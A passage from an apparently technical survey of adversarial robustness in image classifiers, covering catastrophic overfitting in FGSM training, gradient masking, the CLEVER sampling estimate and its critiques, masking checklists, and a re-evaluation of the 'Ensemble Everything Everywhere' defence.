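to the loss, where η is a random perturbation in the ball. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so shrinking both does not reduce it. The following accuracies are averages over five training runs on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of the same size as in training.

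| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both perturbation sizes, but it made training about three times as slow as FGSM. At ε = 8/255 there is little reason to use it, because two-step PGD was slightly more robust and needs only three gradient computations per update, compared with two for FGSM. At ε = 16/255, two-step PGD was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, and adding GradAlign to it raised robust accuracy to 29.8%.

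To check for masking, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also attacked the GradAlign networks with AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 44.5% at ε = 8/255 and 20.6% at ε = 16/255. The eight-point drop at the larger ε means that PGD had missed many adversarial examples. They gave no AutoAttack result for ten-step PGD training at that ε, so it is unclear whether GradAlign networks are unusual in this respect.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. The runs were not repeated with different random seeds, so the reversal could be due to chance.

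In 2022, Li and Yu observed the same event in the local linearity error, which rose abruptly in the epoch when robustness to PGD disappeared. Their linearity penalty and GradAlign gave almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.3% and 44.1%, but an epoch took 1.5 minutes with their penalty and 3.3 minutes with GradAlign. The 45.8% mentioned earlier is for a version that also used flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

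### Masking under private training

Differentially private training limits how much a network can reveal about any single training example. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. These gradients are with respect to the weights, so the method is not designed to affect sensitivity to the input.

Tursynbek and co-authors had found that some private networks resisted gradient-based attacks unusually well. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the experiment on MNIST with two small convolutional networks and concluded that some of this robustness came from gradient masking. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the success rate of PGD on one network levelled off below 100% after about 10 steps, although the perturbation limit of 0.3 was large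 enough for PGD to fool the other private networks every time.

The second network, a version of LeNet, had no such plateau. More noise at C = 10 made it less robust, and the version without privacy was the most robust. A benefit that depends on a small change in architecture is weak evidence that privacy protects against attacks. The noise is proportional to C, so these settings add noise with a standard deviation of 20 or 30, compared with at most 3 when C = 1. Such noise might produce large weights and saturate the loss, which would explain why more PGD steps do not help the attack, but the plateau alone does not establish this.

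Clipping without noise may also cause masking. Gomes tested only one network trained with clipped weight gradients and no other defence. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 54% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack. The PGD result is a clearer sign of masking than the FGSM result, because an ordinary ResNet-18 also kept 43% accuracy under FGSM.

### Whether gradient penalties mask

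A penalty on the input gradient could plausibly mask gradients, because it directly reduces the quantity that attacks use but does not limit β. Papernot and colleagues argued that any defence that provides robustness only in a small neighbourhood of the training data masks gradients.

Their evidence came from MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. The table gives the success rates of FGSM applied to the network itself and to a substitute.

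| ε in training | ε in attack | Direct attack | Attack through substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The attack through the substitute succeeded far more often than the direct attack on the network trained at ε = 0.15, which shows that this network masked its gradients. Papernot and colleagues attributed the masking to the small training perturbations. But they trained with a single-step attack, which can cause masking by itself, so the result provides little evidence about gradient penalties. They did not try a multi-step attack, so the low success rates at ε = 0.3 do not prove robustness.

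Gomes tested penalized networks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Jacobian penalty limits the gradients of all the scores. For comparison, the table includes adversarial training with PGD and the catastrophically overfitted network.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, weak | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, strong | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
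| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, overfitted | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracy gap between FGSM and AutoAttack was 7 to 8.5 points for the penalized networks and 7.5 for adversarial training, compared with 73 for the overfitted network. The Jacobian penalty gave little robustness at this size, but that weakness was visible under the gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet, the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues withstood AutoAttack almost as well as adversarial training, so its robustness did not depend on misleading gradients.

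Part of the disagreement is about definitions. By Papernot and colleagues' definition, a network that is robust within 1/255 but not within 8/255 is masked. However, if an attacker can find the adversarial examples at 8/255 by following gradients, the network is only weakly robust, and its gradients are not masked. By this second standard, gradient penalties do not rule out masking, but they do not usually seem to cause it.

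## Estimating sensitivity from sampled gradients and testing for masking

A small gradient at one input does not rule out a steep slope nearby, so one remedy is to compute the gradient at many nearby inputs and use the largest. This is possible for networks of any size, but the result is only an estimate, and masking can distort that estimate just as it can make an attack fail.

### How CLEVER works

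Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER to estimate Hein and Andriushchenko's certified radius, m/L(R), for networks too large for a proof. For an image x and one competing class, with score difference h and margin m, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x and compute the dual norm of ∇h at each.
2. Keep the largest of these norms, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
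3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. In this distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, where b sets the spread and c the shape.
4. Use the upper end a as the estimate of L(R). The score is m/a, or R if that is smaller.

The fitted a can be larger than every sampled norm. A theorem about the maximum of many independent samples justifies the fit. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a distribution that is not just a single value, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The gradient norms of a Lipschitz function cannot exceed L, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end.

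Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant on each linear piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values. With enough samples, the maximum equals the largest of these values, which is the case the theorem excludes. In practice, the networks have so many pieces that the norms look continuous, and a statistical test rejected the reverse Weibull fit for at most 7% of images on any network. But a good fit to the observed maxima does not guarantee a correct estimate of the true maximum, because a steep region that no sample reached has no effect on the fit.

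### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER with R = 5 on 11 networks, four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They compared the scores with the distances to adversarial examples found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives average Euclidean distances for some of the networks and target classes.

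| Network | Target class | CLEVER score | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.146 | 0.372 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| Convolutional with bounded ReLU, MNIST | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |

A valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance of an adversarial example, so the last two rows prove that many of those scores were too high. For Inception-v3, the score was too high for 23% of images, although the average score was below the average attack distance. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. But on the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score was more than twice the attack distance. In a separate test of that network on 100 images, with no fixed target class, the score averaged 0.219 and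 the attack distance 0.253.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that computes proven bounds on the Lipschitz constant. CLEVER's estimates were on average about 1% lower than those bounds. At least some of the networks had a single input, which is the easiest case for sampling. Even so, at one point in the training of a ReLU network, CLEVER estimated the constant at 127, while its estimates at every other point were below 4. Only the proven bound showed that 127 was an error.

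### Goodfellow's objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Ian Goodfellow argues that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to a vulnerable network. This rounding hardly changes the image, so the network remains vulnerable, but it makes the output constant between jumps. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust.

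CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, which cannot have jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

For images, the ramps would have to be extremely narrow to make every sampled gradient zero. A sampled gradient is zero only if none of the sample's pixel values is on a ramp. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion. For none of these to be on a ramp, the ramps must fill well under a billionth of each step, which makes their slope more than a billion. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as a step, and at that width practically every sample of a CIFAR-10 image would have a nonzero gradient. The counterexample still proves that CLEVER gives no guarantee for Lipschitz functions in general, but the realistic danger is from actual rounding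 steps, which some defences use.

Goodfellow also points out that computers round all their results. If a sigmoid inside the network saturates, its derivative can round to zero, and the user gets a high score without any warning.

### What the reply answers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER avoids saturation at the output because it differentiates the logits, not the probabilities. That is a good answer for defences such as defensive distillation, but it does not help with Goodfellow's example of saturated sigmoids inside a network.

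They also argued that sampling many perturbed images is likely to reach beyond a small region of masked gradients around the data. This helps if the gradients are misleading only very close to the image, but not if the steep region is a small part of the ball.

For rounding steps, they adopted a technique that Athalye and colleagues had used to break defences. It rounds the image as usual but treats the derivative of the rounding as 1. They tested this on an ImageNet network with each of two defences, rounding pixels to 3 bits and JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 with rounding and 0.278 with compression, so the masking no longer raised the score.

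The evaluator has to know which step causes the masking, and even then the score can be too high. For example, let h(x) = q(x) − 0.1, where q rounds x down to a multiple of 0.125. At x = 0.126, h is 0.025, so taking the slope as 1 gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 0.025. But if x falls by just over 0.001, q drops to zero and h becomes −0.1, so the estimate is about 25 times too large.

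Weng and colleagues concluded that their results remedied Goodfellow's concerns. Their results addressed several causes of masking, but not his main objection, because their method still produces an estimate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also concludes that CLEVER has a soundness problem. More generally, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that unless the sample contains every possible input, the data can give a lower confidence bound on a Lipschitz constant but not the upper bound that a certificate requires.

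The reply also introduced a second-order score, computed by sampling Hessian norms, estimating β from them and applying the second-order radius formula. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, this score was higher than the first-order one for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. This fits the earlier comparison of the two formulas, in which the second-order radius did best for small margins. But the estimate of β has the same weakness as the estimate of L.

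### Why sampling fails in many dimensions

Suppose the gradient is large only inside a smaller ball with half the radius of the sampled one. In one dimension, half of the samples would land in the smaller ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the smaller ball fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so no sample would land in it at any feasible sample size.

Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. With R = 5, a uniform sample has about a 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of lying within 4.95 of the image. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial examples for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network were on average only 0.195 away, so CLEVER practically never computed a gradient that close to an image. A smaller R would move the samples closer but would not make them more likely to land in a small steep region.

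Random sampling can miss even a steep region that extends across much of the ball. Suppose h starts to fall sharply once the input has moved by 0.5 in one direction. A random sample typically moves by only 5/√3072, or 0.09, in that direction, and the probability that it moves by more than 0.5 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that any of 512,000 samples reaches the steep part is less than 1%, but an attacker who knows the direction needs a step only slightly longer than 0.5.

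Estimating L from the slopes between pairs of random points works even worse, because the line between two such points is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. When Weng and colleagues tried an older method of this kind on a convolutional MNIST network, it estimated the distance to the boundary with a random class as 9.6, although the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 2.0. A result in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) illustrates how estimating L from such slopes becomes harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

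A known curvature bound β can turn sampled gradients into a valid bound, provided that the samples cover the whole ball. If every point is within a distance s of a sample, then

L ≤ (largest sampled gradient norm) + βs.

For tanh between 1 and 3, the slope at the midpoint is 0.071 and β = 0.77, so a single sample there gives a bound of 0.84. Four evenly spaced samples, at 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, reduce s to 0.25. The largest sampled slope is then 0.28 and the bound is 0.47, close to the true local constant of 0.42.

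In n dimensions, covering a ball of radius R takes at least (R/s)ⁿ samples, because each sample covers a ball of radius s. Reducing s from R to R/2 therefore takes at least 1,024 samples in ten dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. Even if placed perfectly, CLEVER's 512,000 samples would reduce s by at most 0.4%, so the proven bound would be hardly better than g + βR, which needs only the gradient at the image.

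### Tests for masking

When no useful proof is available, researchers look for signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- **Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can correct its direction after each step, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- **Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.** An attacker with full access to the network can do everything that one without it can.
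- **Unlimited perturbations do not always succeed.** Without a limit, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can assign to the correct class every time.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Following a useful gradient should be far more effective than guessing.
- **A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.** Every perturbation allowed by the smaller limit is still allowed.

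Two of the published defences that Gomes tested clearly showed the last sign. When the limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 points for Feature Scatter, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine published defences.

Each sign is evidence that the attack is too weak, but Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may not cover every case of masking. For example, a catastrophically overfitted network does not show the first sign, because PGD defeats it and FGSM does not. Gomes therefore added a sixth sign, a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks.

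Many papers nevertheless treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) draws this conclusion for its own defence. Accuracy was 43.7% under PGD with 20 steps at ε = 8/255, 59.2% under an attack through another network, and zero at ε = 64/255. For the images that had survived PGD, 100 random perturbations of each produced no adversarial examples.

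The random test adds very little to this evidence. If h is linear, changing every pixel value randomly by ε or −ε typically changes h by ε times the Euclidean norm of the gradient. The worst perturbation changes it by ε times the ℓ1 norm, which can be 55 times as large for a CIFAR-10 image. Random perturbations can therefore fail to find an adversarial example even when the network is very vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues suggested 100,000 or more samples, but even that many would detect only extreme cases.

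Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that passes all five tests and still masks its gradients. The defence adds random noise to the network's weights or internal values. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, with and without noise in the weights. Accuracy under PGD was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding such an attack to the checklist.

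An attack can also overestimate robustness without masking. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes losses with several terms, one of which can dominate the gradient and pull the attack in a poor direction. It identifies four defences that passed the tests for obfuscated gradients but whose robustness had been overestimated in this way.

### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes argued that masking is a matter of degree and proposed five measures of it, each averaged over images:

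- **Gradient norm:** the length of the loss gradient at the image.
- **FGSM–PGD cosine:** the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find.
- **Linearity error:** the local linearity error of the predicted class's score, divided by the size of the true score.
- **PGD collinearity:** the cosine of the angle between the perturbations after consecutive PGD steps.
- **Boundary cosine:** the cosine of the angle between the gradient of a score difference at the image and its gradient at the nearest boundary point that an attack called DeepFool finds. (Gomes calls this "robustness information".)

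Gomes judged the measures by comparing them with the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. The table gives this gap for AutoAttack, in percentage points, and the five measures for six of the CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks and the linearity error use ε = 8/255.

| Training | Gap | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD cosine | Linearity error | PGD collinearity | Boundary cosine |
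|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 7 | 0.012 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 7.5 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Feature Scatter | 32.5 | 0.021 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary | 43 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Clipped weight gradients | 54 | 0.101 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| FGSM, overfitted | 73 | 0.397 | 0.07 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

According to Gomes, the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity tracked the gap best. The gradient norm and the linearity error also tracked it well overall, but the gradient norm did not distinguish Feature Scatter from PGD training. The boundary cosine tracked it worst. It was 0.79 for a network that had overfitted to FGSM at ε = 16/255, but only 0.51 for a published defence with no other sign of masking. Gomes suggests that it depends too much on how well DeepFool works on each network.

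The ordinary network has almost the same FGSM–PGD cosine as the overfitted one, even though PGD completely defeats the ordinary network. These measures detect a loss that is far from linear, which is a warning sign of masking only if the network also seems to resist attacks. Typical values depend on the architecture, so Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same type.

All of these comparisons treat accuracy under AutoAttack as close to the truth, which it is not for every defence.

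### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax. This rule shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. They reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks without a size limit produced images that resembled the target class, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

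In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and found strong evidence of masking in two tests.

They first plotted the loss over a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they held the random choices fixed, though a significant local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many random draws also gave a smoother overall shape, with small spikes. The randomness therefore caused much of the difficulty for gradient attacks.

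The second test, devised by Zimmermann and co-authors, checks the attack on a problem with a known answer. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from existing techniques. In the main one, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, found adversarial examples for that version and applied them to the real defence. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255. Each row from "Examples from the version without CrossMax" onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

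| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with one based on a version of PGD that adapts its step size lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 51 percentage points. Some of the perturbations still resembled the target class, so interpretable gradients are not reliable evidence of robustness.

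A bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures above are from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program that can access only the original defence and the original images.
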